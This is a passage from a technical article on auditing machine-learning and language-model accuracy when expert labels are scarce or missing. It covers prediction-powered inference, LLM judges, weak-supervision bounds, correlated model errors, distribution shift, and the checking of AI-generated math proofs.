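The split design halves the uncertainty about precision because the officer reads four times as many flagged reports. It widens the interval for recall because nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the few missed faults, and she reads fewer of the unflagged reports that contain them. One more fault among the 200 unflagged reports would add 440 to the estimated number missed and lower recall from 86% to 83%. The split design suits a company worried about wasted call-outs. If a missed gas leak is the greater danger, the random design is better. It is also close to the best design for estimating recall, since the narrowest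 interval at these fault rates would come from reading about 30 flagged and 370 unflagged reports.

Recall is hard to estimate from small counts. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) treats the same problem for document searches, where assessors sample retrieved and unretrieved documents separately. In a representative scenario, the usual recall estimate was strongly biased and its distribution was far from the normal distribution that simple intervals assume. With the company's figures, a symmetric interval around 86% would run from 73% to almost 100%, understating how low recall could be. An audit that found no missed faults among 200 unflagged reports would put recall at 100%, but about one audit in 20 would find none even if the true rate were 1.5%, or some 1,300 missed faults in the archive.

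### Adding an automatic judge

The officer has time to check only a sample of the outputs, but a program can check them all. Suppose the company also has a language model write a one-line summary of each report for the tenants, and wants to know what share of the 100,000 summaries are accurate. A second language model judges every summary and accepts 90% of them. On a random audit sample of 400, this judge accepts 91%, while experts accept 87%. The judge's rate on the sample is 4 points too high, so the company subtracts 4 points from 90% and estimates that 86% of all the summaries are accurate.

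This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. Let $f(X)$ be 1 if the judge accepts an output and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y$ be the expert's verdict in the same form. With $N$ outputs that only the judge has checked, marked with a tilde, and $n$ that an expert has checked too, the estimate is

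$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

The second average measures the judge's bias. Survey statisticians have long called this formula the "difference estimator". It is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the audit sample represents the archive and nobody used the sample to train the judge or adjust its prompt.

The 95% interval is

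$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the judge's error and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its verdicts. The second term almost vanishes when $N$ is large. Expert labels alone give an interval of $\pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2_Y/n}$, so the judge helps when its errors vary less than the experts' verdicts do.

For the summaries, the experts' labels alone give 87% ± 3.3 points. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of the sample and wrongly rejects 1% narrows the interval to ± 2.4 points. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% and wrongly rejects 6% has the same 4-point bias but widens the interval to ± 3.9 points, so the company should ignore it. A judge breaks even when it disagrees with the experts on about 11% of summaries. One that accepted everything would disagree on 13% and contribute nothing, because its verdict would be the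 same for good and bad summaries.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with poor judges by adding a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{archive}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the experts' acceptance rate, and the other two averages are the judge's acceptance rates on the archive and on the sample. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method (87% plus 90% minus 91%), and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses the expert labels alone. Compared with using the expert labels alone, the best $\lambda$ multiplies the variance by about $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. This makes the interval 30% narrower for the better judge. For the worse one, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.2 and the interval is only 2% narrower.

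The company has to estimate the best weight for *PPI++* from the same few labels, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that this estimate adds variance. The method therefore improves on the plain average of the labels only when the judge's verdicts correlate strongly enough with the truth for the sample size, although *PPI++* presents its intervals as always improving on labels alone. If there is no correlation, the method always does worse than the plain average. This is a small worry with 400 labels and a decent judge, but it could be a serious one with 20 labels.

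Using a judge without correction is much worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations with judges that are right 60%, 70% or 80% of the time on both good and bad outputs. With the 80% judge, a model that is 90% accurate would appear to be 74% accurate, because the judge wrongly rejects 18% of all outputs and wrongly accepts only 2%. More verdicts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. In these simulations, the uncorrected intervals missed the true accuracy far too often, except where wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancelled out. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the original method.

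The gains on real data are smaller but useful. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a test on R-Judge, a benchmark about the safety of AI agents' behaviour, where the judge was off by about 13 points. The corrected 90% confidence intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than those from expert labels alone. Matching that width with expert labels alone would take 42% to 56% more of them.

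When the company has no suitable judge, it may have to train one on the same few expert labels. Zrnic and Candès (2023) introduced a method for this, called cross-prediction, in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. It splits the labels into parts, trains on all but one part, measures the bias on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. They found it consistently more powerful than setting aside one fixed portion for training.

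### Choosing what to audit by the model's confidence

Many models attach a confidence to each output, and an auditor may be tempted to read only the doubtful ones. That would find mistakes quickly but give a biased accuracy figure, because it leaves out the confident mistakes. Choi and colleagues examined a safer use of the same numbers in October 2026. They divide the outputs into strata, or groups, by confidence, sample at random within each, and weight the results by size:

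$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j \hat\theta_j$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of all outputs in stratum $j$, and $\hat\theta_j$ is the accuracy the experts find there. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, since they are only used to assign outputs to strata. This is useful because the models were badly overconfident. On a set of 1,000 questions with images, accuracy ranged from 27% to 64%, and one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by almost 60 percentage points.

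Choi and colleagues took multiple-choice benchmarks with complete answer keys, hid the keys, and simulated 5,000 audits for each number of labels and each way of dividing them. The language model GPT-5.5 correctly answered 80.5% of the text questions. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of labels and 2.46 when each got labels in proportion to its size. Most answers fell into a few strata, so dividing the labels equally put too many in the nearly empty ones.

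Comparing those two figures exaggerates the saving, because no sensible auditor would start from equal shares. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points by the ordinary formula, and proportional allocation saves roughly a fifth of the labels compared with that. Labels reduce the error most in strata that are both large and uncertain, so the best split makes $n_j$ proportional to $\pi_j\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}$. Nobody knows $\theta_j$ in advance, and even with the true values the error fell only to 2.41 points. An auditor can approximate this split by reading ten outputs from each stratum first, but must then keep those pilot readings separate in the calculation, because their results influenced how many more to read.

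The same work tested whether a judge saves expert labels. Suppose the judge accepts a share $s$ of correct answers and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones. Its overall acceptance rate $q$ and the model's accuracy $\theta$ then satisfy

$$q = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

Experts check some answers to estimate $s$ and $\alpha$, and the formula then converts the judge's acceptance rate into an estimate of the accuracy $\theta$. If $s$ and $\alpha$ are close, small errors in either cause large errors in $\theta$.

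Eight models judged one another's answers, which made 56 pairs on each benchmark. Using the judge reduced the number of expert labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs on the text questions and in none on the image questions. A judge's accuracy did not reliably indicate whether it would save labels. GPT-5.5 was 89% accurate when judging a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and cut the labels needed by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many expert labels as a plain random audit. When most answers are right, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything, but its judgments then do little to help the auditor identify the wrong answers.

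This result is weaker evidence against prediction-powered inference than it might seem. The formula for $\theta$ relies on the judge for the final figure and uses the experts only to assess the judge, whereas PPI++ starts from the experts' own acceptance rate and can give a weak judge a weight near zero. However, the comparison favours the judge by leaving out the work of finding enough wrong answers to estimate $\alpha$. The tests used multiple-choice questions with known answers, and judges may do better or worse on open-ended text.

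### Whether to spend expert labels on training

The company can't use the labels in the audit sample to improve the network. How much it loses as a result depends on how useful weak labels are once a project has any expert labels, which is disputed.

Zhu and colleagues had found that, without expert-labelled validation data, weakly supervised methods barely beat their own weak labels. They then tested the same expert labels as training data. The validation sets of their eight datasets held between 178 and 12,000 examples, and a network trained directly on those examples beat all five weakly supervised methods in almost every case. They next shrank the sets to between 5 and 50 examples per class. When the labels were used for validation, about 30 per class gave most of the benefit. When they were used for training, 10 per class were enough to beat COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised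 methods, on three of the four text classification tasks. With fewer than 5 per class, COSINE was still ahead. On the hardest task, tagging 18 kinds of names and terms in text, direct training needed 400 labelled sentences to beat COSINE, only 0.3% of the number that COSINE used with weak labels.

They also trained models on weak labels first and expert labels afterwards. This helped, but with 50 expert labels per class (or 500 sentences for the tagging tasks), the weak labels added less than one point on six of the eight datasets. The most useful expert labels contradicted the weak ones. Performance fell substantially when more than 70% of the expert labels agreed with the weak ones.

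Zhang and colleagues responded with a harder benchmark of five text classification tasks, including banking queries, product reviews and unfair contract terms. They compared training on expert labels alone with training on weak labels, either alone or followed by training on expert labels. They measured the crossover point, the number of expert labels at which weak labels stop helping. It was below 200 on four of six older datasets, much as Zhu's group had found, but above 1,000 for the banking queries and product reviews. On a task about chemicals and proteins, rewriting the rules that produce the weak labels raised the labels' precision from 55% to 63% and moved the crossover from about 800 to about 1,600. For the contract terms, weak labels still helped when all 200 available expert labels were used for training. The results table gives an F1 score of 0.58 with weak labels and 0.35 without,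 although the text puts the gap at 5%.

Some of the disagreement disappears when the labels are counted per class. A thousand banking queries spread over 77 intents is only about 13 per intent, within the range where Zhu's group saw direct training catch up. The contract terms are so unevenly distributed that a random sample of 200 labels has fewer than 20 for eight of the nine classes combined. The chemical task is harder to reconcile because its crossover is at 80 to 160 labels per class. Part of that gap may arise because Zhang's group also trained the weakly supervised network on the expert labels, while Zhu's main comparison used them only for validation.

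The property company's readings fall into two classes, but one class is rare, so 100 random readings would contain only about ten faults. If the company uses those 100 for choosing settings or for training and keeps 300 for the audit, its intervals widen by about 15%. That seems worthwhile, since a few dozen expert labels can make a large difference to the network. Using all 400 for training might produce a slightly better network, but the company could not then measure its accuracy directly and would have to rely on bounds that need further assumptions.

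### When the expert labels are wrong

Every calculation so far has assumed that the expert is right. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption for two widely used benchmarks, BIRD and Spider, which test whether a program can turn an English question into a database query. Each question comes with a reference query, and a program scores a point if its query returns the same result.

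Two doctoral students reviewed 200 random questions from BIRD's development set of 1,534, and professors settled their disagreements. The reference query was wrong for 68 of them, or 34%, with a Wilson interval of 28% to 41%. One question asked for the accounts of all clients who met a condition, but its reference query returned only one. BIRD's maintainers had released a reviewed version of the set in November 2025, after a programme involving five doctoral students and several engineers, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors.

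Even these corrected labels involve judgement. On a set of 298 questions that included the 200, the two students agreed on 86% before the professors stepped in. Of the 166 confirmed errors, 14 were questions with more than one reasonable reading. Other audits have put BIRD's error rate from 7% to more than 50%, partly because they define an error differently.

SALUS itself is a weakly supervised auditor. Four language models each write a query for every question, and 44 labelling rules compare the results, the structure of the queries and the wording of the question. A label model merges the votes. Small decision trees, trained on the label model's most confident labels, then learn which language model to trust on each kind of query. On the 200 random questions, SALUS found 91% of the wrong references, and 81% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score was 0.86, but fell to 0.82 when Zhou and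 colleagues excluded the evaluated questions from its training data, even though that training used only weak labels. An auditor should therefore expect somewhat worse results on new questions than the score of 0.86 suggests.

SALUS flagged 42.8% of the full development set. Zhou and colleagues corrected this figure with the formula that Choi and colleagues used for judges, and estimated that 39% of the references were wrong, with an interval of 33% to 45%, barely narrower than the one from the 200 expert readings alone. Prediction-powered inference gives a narrower interval from the same data. SALUS flagged 38.5% of the sample and the experts found 34% of it wrong, so the estimate is $42.8 - (38.5 - 34) = 38.3\%$, plus or minus about 5 points. The published estimates are 37% for the November 2025 version of BIRD and 27% for Spider.

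Errors on this scale can change which system looks best. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, with 37% of BIRD's references wrong, a lead of less than 5.09 points is not reliable evidence that one system is better. By that standard, the top system on the development set isn't reliably better than any of the next 20. They assume that correcting the references would shift scores at random and by the largest possible amount, which probably overstates the uncertainty. But if the wrong references systematically favour one style of query, the ranking could be misleading even where the lead is larger.

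The property company's most fragile figure is its recall, which depends on three faults found among 200 unflagged reports. If the safety officer mistakes 1% of harmless reports for faults, about two of those three would be harmless, the archive would contain about 440 missed faults instead of 1,320, and the true recall would be close to 95%. A second expert can reread the three reports in minutes. She should also reread a random selection of the reports that the officer called harmless, in case the officer overlooked a fault.

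## Bounding accuracy when there are no expert labels

If the property company had no safety officer, it would still have 100,000 reports, the rules' votes and the network's flags, and it could fit a label model. It couldn't calculate the network's accuracy from these, but it could find the highest and lowest values the accuracy might have.

### Why unlabelled data leave accuracy open

The archive contains each report's text and votes. Because the network's flag depends only on the text, we can calculate how often the network flags reports with a given combination of votes. The label model estimates what share of all reports with that combination describe real faults. But we don't have the text, votes and true label together for any single report.

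In a group of reports on which the rules cast the same votes, the label model might estimate that 70% are faults while the network flags 60%. All of the flagged reports might be faults, or half of them might be harmless. The company would see the same data either way, so the accuracy is not identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions don't fix it to a single value, and collecting more unlabelled reports doesn't help.

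Write $a$ for the share of faults, $b$ for the share of flagged reports, and $t$ for the share that are both. The network is right on the reports that are both and on those that are neither:

$$\text{accuracy} = t + (1 - a - b + t) = 1 - a - b + 2t$$

The overlap $t$ can't exceed the smaller of $a$ and $b$. It also can't be less than zero or less than $a + b - 1$, because two sets that add up to more than the whole group must overlap. Therefore

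$$|a+b-1| \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

Statisticians call such limits Fréchet bounds. In the example, $t$ lies between 0.30 and 0.60, so accuracy lies between 0.30 and 0.90. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.95, accuracy lies between 0.90 and 1.00. The width of the accuracy range is always twice the smallest of $a$, $1-a$, $b$ and $1-b$, so the range is narrow when the label model is nearly certain about the group or when the network gives almost the whole group the same label.

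The company could get a single figure by assuming that flags and faults are independent within the group, which gives $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$. This assumption is hard to defend, because the company trained a network expecting the text to contain information about faults beyond the votes. If the text contained none, the assumption would hold, but no network could do better than flagging the whole group, which is right 70% of the time.

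For the whole archive, the company adds up the results for each combination of votes. These invented figures sort the combinations into three groups:

| Rules' votes | Reports | Faults (label model) | Flags | Flags that could be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote for "fault" | 78,000 | 800 | 800 | 0 to 800 |
| Votes conflict | 17,000 | 4,500 | 6,600 | 0 to 4,500 |
| Every vote is "fault" | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,600 | 4,100 to 4,500 |

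Accuracy is between 86% and 98%, but a program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. Between 4,100 and 9,800 of the 12,000 flags are correct, so precision could be from 34% to 82%, and recall from 42% to 100%. The safety officer read 200 flagged reports and narrowed the range for precision to between 63% and 76%.

### The general method and its results

Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, extend this calculation to any number of classes and to other measures such as precision. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the true label and $Z$ the combination of votes. The bounds are

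$$L = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} E_\pi[g(X,Y,Z)], \qquad U = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} E_\pi[g(X,Y,Z)]$$

Here $\Pi$ contains every way of pairing inputs, true labels and votes that matches both the archive's record of inputs with votes and the label model's estimate of true labels with votes. For accuracy, $g$ is 1 when the network's label equals the true one and 0 otherwise. The method turns this search into a convex optimisation problem with one adjustable number for each pairing of a label with a combination of votes, so longer documents or larger images don't make the problem bigger. It also gives a confidence interval for each bound. A larger archive narrows those intervals but doesn't close the gap between $L$ and $U$.

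The researchers tested the method on public datasets and checked the results against the expert labels. The table shows four tasks with more than two classes: news topics (AG News), relations between words (SemEval), types of question (TREC), and relations between chemicals and proteins (ChemProt). They trained a separate classifier with each label model, so the true accuracy can differ between the two halves of a row.

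| Dataset | Bounds with Snorkel | True accuracy | Bounds with Fu and colleagues' label model | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.42 to 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.12 to 0.61 | 0.76 |
| SemEval | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.32 |
| TREC | 0.31 to 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.29 | 0.27 |
| ChemProt | 0.37 to 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.05 to 0.23 | 0.46 |

The Snorkel bounds contain the true accuracy every time, but they are wide. By comparison, a random sample of 100 expert labels on AG News would typically place an accuracy of 76% between 67% and 83%. On two-class tasks, the bounds were narrow for spam comments on YouTube and for the Commercial dataset, but wide for IMDB film reviews and for CDR, the chemical-disease task. The test also relied partly on expert labels, because the researchers gave the label models the true class proportions from the training data. The property company would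 have to guess how common faults are.

Better label sources can tighten the bounds. When Maia Polo and colleagues used only three prompts to one language model as sources for the YouTube task, the bounds were uninformative. Adding five good sources narrowed and raised them, while adding random votes did not. The researchers had picked those five using the true labels, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor could find good sources without such labels.

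The bounds can also help a company choose among versions of a network. The same team trained 8 versions for each dataset scored by accuracy and 40 for each scored by F1, then compared the version with the highest lower bound with the one that scored best on 100 expert-labelled examples. Choosing by the lower bound gave better results on Tennis, a video dataset (an F1 score of 0.76 against 0.71), and on Commercial (0.96 against 0.91). On AG News, IMDB and the Yelp reviews, the two methods gave results within 0.01 of each other. On YouTube, choosing by the labels gave a slightly higher accuracy, 0.91 against 0.89. The researchers conclude that the bounds are most useful where they are narrow. YouTube is an exception, although the difference there is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

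The method works only for tasks with a fixed list of possible labels and votes. It can't bound the quality of free text, such as the company's one-line summaries, unless the question is first reduced to a choice like "accurate" or "inaccurate". Using many rules is also a problem, because it spreads the reports across too many combinations of votes. Ten rules that can each vote "fault", vote "no fault" or abstain have 59,049 possible combinations, and the company's archive has fewer than two reports per combination on average. A smaller, carefully chosen set of rules may give better bounds.

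### When the label model is wrong

With Fu and colleagues' label model, the bounds missed the true accuracy on three of the four datasets. On SemEval, they were two points apart and 18 points too low. A narrow range doesn't show that the bounds are right, because the calculation assumes that the label model's probabilities are correct.

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the error in each bound is at most a constant times the label model's largest error on any combination of votes. The constant is 1 for accuracy in a two-class task, as the formula above shows. An auditor who trusts each of the label model's probabilities to be within 5 percentage points of the truth can therefore widen the range by 5 points at each end.

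Rules that share mistakes can cause much larger errors. In the earlier example of two rules with a shared keyword list, the label model gave the third rule's answer a probability of 4.8% on reports where that answer was right 62.5% of the time. Suppose that answer is "fault" and the network flags 5% of these reports. Using the label model's figure, the bounds on the network's accuracy are 90% and almost 100%, but the correct bounds are 32.5% and 42.5%. Before using the bounds, a company should calculate them with more than one label model and investigate any large difference.

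### Estimating error from disagreement

Another approach gives a single estimate of the error rate by training the same network twice. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) changed only the random starting weights or the order of the training images, then counted how often the two networks disagreed on new, unlabelled images. If each network has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, their disagreement can range from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to $2\varepsilon$, when they never err on the same image. In the experiments it was close to $\varepsilon$, with the error rate typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. A disagreement of 10% would therefore suggest an error rate of 10% to 13%.

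This works when the training runs are calibrated as a group. Imagine training the network many times and collecting the reports that a share $q$ of the runs flag. Calibration means that a share $q$ of those reports are faults. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

which is also the probability that two random runs disagree. At $q = 0.9$, both are 18%. If only 70% of those reports were faults, the runs would still disagree 18% of the time, but the error rate would be $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 34\%$.

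Weak labels undermine this condition. Two networks that both copy a 90% accurate rule never disagree, even though each is wrong on 10% of reports. Jiang and colleagues trained their networks on the ordinary labels of image benchmarks, but networks trained on weak labels can at best be calibrated to those weak labels. Their disagreement therefore probably measures how well they have learned the rules rather than how often they are correct.

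Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raise a more general objection. The method replaces expert labels with an assumption about calibration, but checking that assumption on new data requires expert labels. They also found that calibration gets worse as the runs disagree more, which is when an auditor most needs the estimate. Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about circularity and added it to their published version. In their own tests on changed data, using networks pretrained on a large image collection, the estimate roughly held for most pairings of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but it failed from photos to cartoons and in both directions between photos and sketches.

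A related method needs expert labels for an older dataset but none for the new one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when different networks' accuracies on old and new data fall on a straight line, the agreement between pairs of those networks falls on nearly the same line. An auditor can fit the line from agreement alone and use it to convert a known accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new data. For example, a network that scored 90% on last year's reports might get an estimate of 78% for this year's. If the agreement points don't form a line, the auditor should not use the method. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal, though *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) also applies it to large pretrained models.

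### When different models share an error

Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

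On the legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. If two models were wrong on the same 20% of questions and matched on 87% of those, they would disagree on 2.6% of all questions. An auditor who used their disagreement rate as the error rate would estimate their accuracy at 97% instead of 80%.

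Some of this agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions, since an attractive wrong option can lead otherwise dissimilar models to the same error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares agreement on wrong answers with how attractive each wrong option is. Shared errors make the auditor's estimate too high whatever their cause.

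Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, proved that one can estimate several classifiers' accuracies from their votes alone, under independence assumptions like those of a label model. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, used a later version of this method to weight the scores of language models that judge other models' answers. This weighting did worse than a plain average of the scores at picking a correct answer in 7 of 10 settings, probably because the judges' errors were not independent.

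*FUSE* includes a check for dependence between judges' errors that needs at least four judges but no expert labels. It calculates how three judges' verdicts vary together and divides that by how two of them vary together. If the errors in every group of three are independent given the truth, the third judge's ratio is the same whichever two others are used. Large differences between these ratios reveal dependence, but the check could still miss a mistake that all the judges share, as can happen with labelling rules.

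Known facts about the labels can add information that votes lack. If one classifier labels a reported repair as completed and another labels it as not started, at least one is wrong. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) combined agreement between classifiers with logical constraints of this kind, and their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets. When classifiers agree on a wrong answer, constraints can reveal the error only if that answer is logically impossible.

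### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy from a model's confidence is to average the confidence over all its answers. If a network's confidence averages 93% over the archive, the company estimates that 93% of the network's answers are right. This assumes that the confidence is calibrated on the new data, but Choi and colleagues found that models can be badly overconfident.

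Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which uses expert labels from older data to correct for this. Let $s(x)$ be the model's confidence on input $x$. The auditor chooses a threshold $\tau$ so that the share of old examples below it equals the model's known error rate there, then counts how many new examples fall below the same threshold:

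$$P_{\text{old}}(s(X) < \tau) = P_{\text{old}}(\text{model is wrong}), \qquad \text{estimated error} = P_{\text{new}}(s(X) < \tau)$$

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy from the share of reports whose confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose the network was wrong on 5% of the reports audited last year, and 5% of all the audited reports had a confidence below 0.62. If 8% of this year's reports fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 92%. The share of reports below the threshold must still match the error rate, but the reports below it don't have to be the ones that are wrong. In tests on image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found ATC's estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

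ATC has also outperformed average confidence in newer tests, though not always. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a cardiac task with test data limited to the two rarest classes. Average confidence was off by about 15 percentage points and ATC by about 3, but ATC was off by about 19 when it used a different confidence score, called "energy". In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence became less reliable as the mix of predicted labels moved away from the training mix. A method that compared the predictions with the mix of labels in the training data was more stable, with most of its errors below 10 points. Its estimates could be wrong, however, if the true mix of labels had changed.

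These estimates can still be better than assuming that nothing has changed. In a simulated test of networks that classify linked items, *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) shows true accuracy falling as the data change. An estimate made without new labels followed this fall closely but not exactly, while the accuracy figure carried over from the old data stayed the same.

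### Why no estimate works under every change

Suppose 10% of last year's reports were faults, and alarming words appeared in 90% of the faults and 10% of the harmless reports. A network that flags every report with an alarming word was right 90% of the time. This year, the share of reports with alarming words rises from 18% to 34%. Three different changes could explain the rise:

| What changed | Faults this year | Accuracy | Flags that are correct |
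|---|---|---|---|
| More real faults, described as before | 30% | 90% | 79% |
| More alarming reports, each as likely as before to be a fault | 18% | 82% | 50% |
| More harmless reports with alarming words, such as routine smoke-alarm checks | 10% | 74% | 26% |

The unlabelled reports could look the same in all three cases, and the network would then produce the same flags with the same confidence. Any method that uses only last year's labelled data and this year's unlabelled reports would therefore give the same accuracy estimate in all three cases, and that estimate would be wrong in at least two of them.

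If the company knows which kind of change has occurred, it can sometimes correct for it by giving last year's expert-checked reports new weights:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{old}}\bigl[w \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(X) \ne Y]\bigr]$$

In the first case, called label shift, only the proportions of the labels change, so the weights are $w = p_{\text{new}}(Y)/p_{\text{old}}(Y)$ and give an error rate of 10%. In the second, called covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes, so the weights are $w = p_{\text{new}}(X)/p_{\text{old}}(X)$ and give an error rate of 18%. Neither set of weights gives the 26% error rate of the third case, where alarming words have become weaker evidence of a fault.

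Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, accuracy on new data is identifiable only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the change together determine the probability of every label for every input. Those probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier, so in general estimating accuracy is as hard as the original task. ATC did well in their tests because the changes in those datasets suited it, and they acknowledge that it must fail under some other changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research on these estimates relies on strong assumptions about the source of a change, whereas real changes in the population can occur together with faults in the data.

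Fréchet bounds have the same weakness if the company applies an old label model to new reports. Routine smoke-alarm checks would make the keyword rule less accurate, so last year's probabilities would be wrong. A few expert labels help far more here than a better formula. If someone read 20 randomly chosen flagged reports from this year, the company should expect about 16 faults in the first case, 10 in the second and 5 in the third.

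## Checking a single output when nobody has the answer

A resident worried about her boiler, or a mathematician with a new proof, needs to know whether one particular output is right, rather than the model's overall accuracy. Software testers call the difficulty of deciding this the test-oracle problem. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is right. Ordinary testing assumes that one exists, because the tester compares the program's result with the answer she expected.

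Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) deals with programs for which nobody has the correct answer, often because people wrote the program to find it. A tester can write a second program independently and compare the two results, which works as long as the programs don't share mistakes. A tester can also recognise some results as impossible without knowing the correct one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys later work, including ways to judge an output using the program's other runs.

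The available checks on a weakly supervised model's output differ mainly in what passing them proves. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, unlike attempts to infer the correct answer from its internal activations.

### Exact checkers

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a model gives two numbers as the factors of a larger one, anyone can multiply them to see whether the answer is correct.

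Many exact checks can only show that an answer is wrong, not that it is right. Suppose the property company's language model summarises a report about flat 21 and writes "flat 12". A short program can catch that error. But the model could get every number right and still write that the technician repaired a leak he only reported.

When the output is a computer program, the auditor can run it on inputs whose correct results she knows. If a bug affects a share $p$ of inputs, the program passes $n$ random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. A bug that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected in 100 tests 37% of the time and in 300 tests 5% of the time. After 300 passes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the program fails on less than about 1% of inputs like the ones she tested, but she has learned little about other kinds of input.

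A machine-checked proof covers every case. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs so that a computer can check each step. The check either passes or fails, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

A small mistake in a formal statement can make it very different from the intended claim. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalised it as a claim about "every even number greater than 2 that is also odd", the theorem would have a very short proof, because no such number exists. Lean would accept the proof even though Goldbach's conjecture remained unproved.

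### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, each with a Lean certificate. The same model found the arguments and formalised them, so if it had misread a problem, the formal statement could have contained the same error, and Lean would still have accepted the proof.

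A much larger release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean proof and 216 do not.

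OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs or correcting claims in some of them. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals.

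The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but they aren't a random sample, so that percentage doesn't estimate the model's error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the part of the release without Lean proofs. To estimate the error rate in that part, an auditor could have experts read a random sample. She should sample whole families of manuscripts, since those that depend on one another can fail together.

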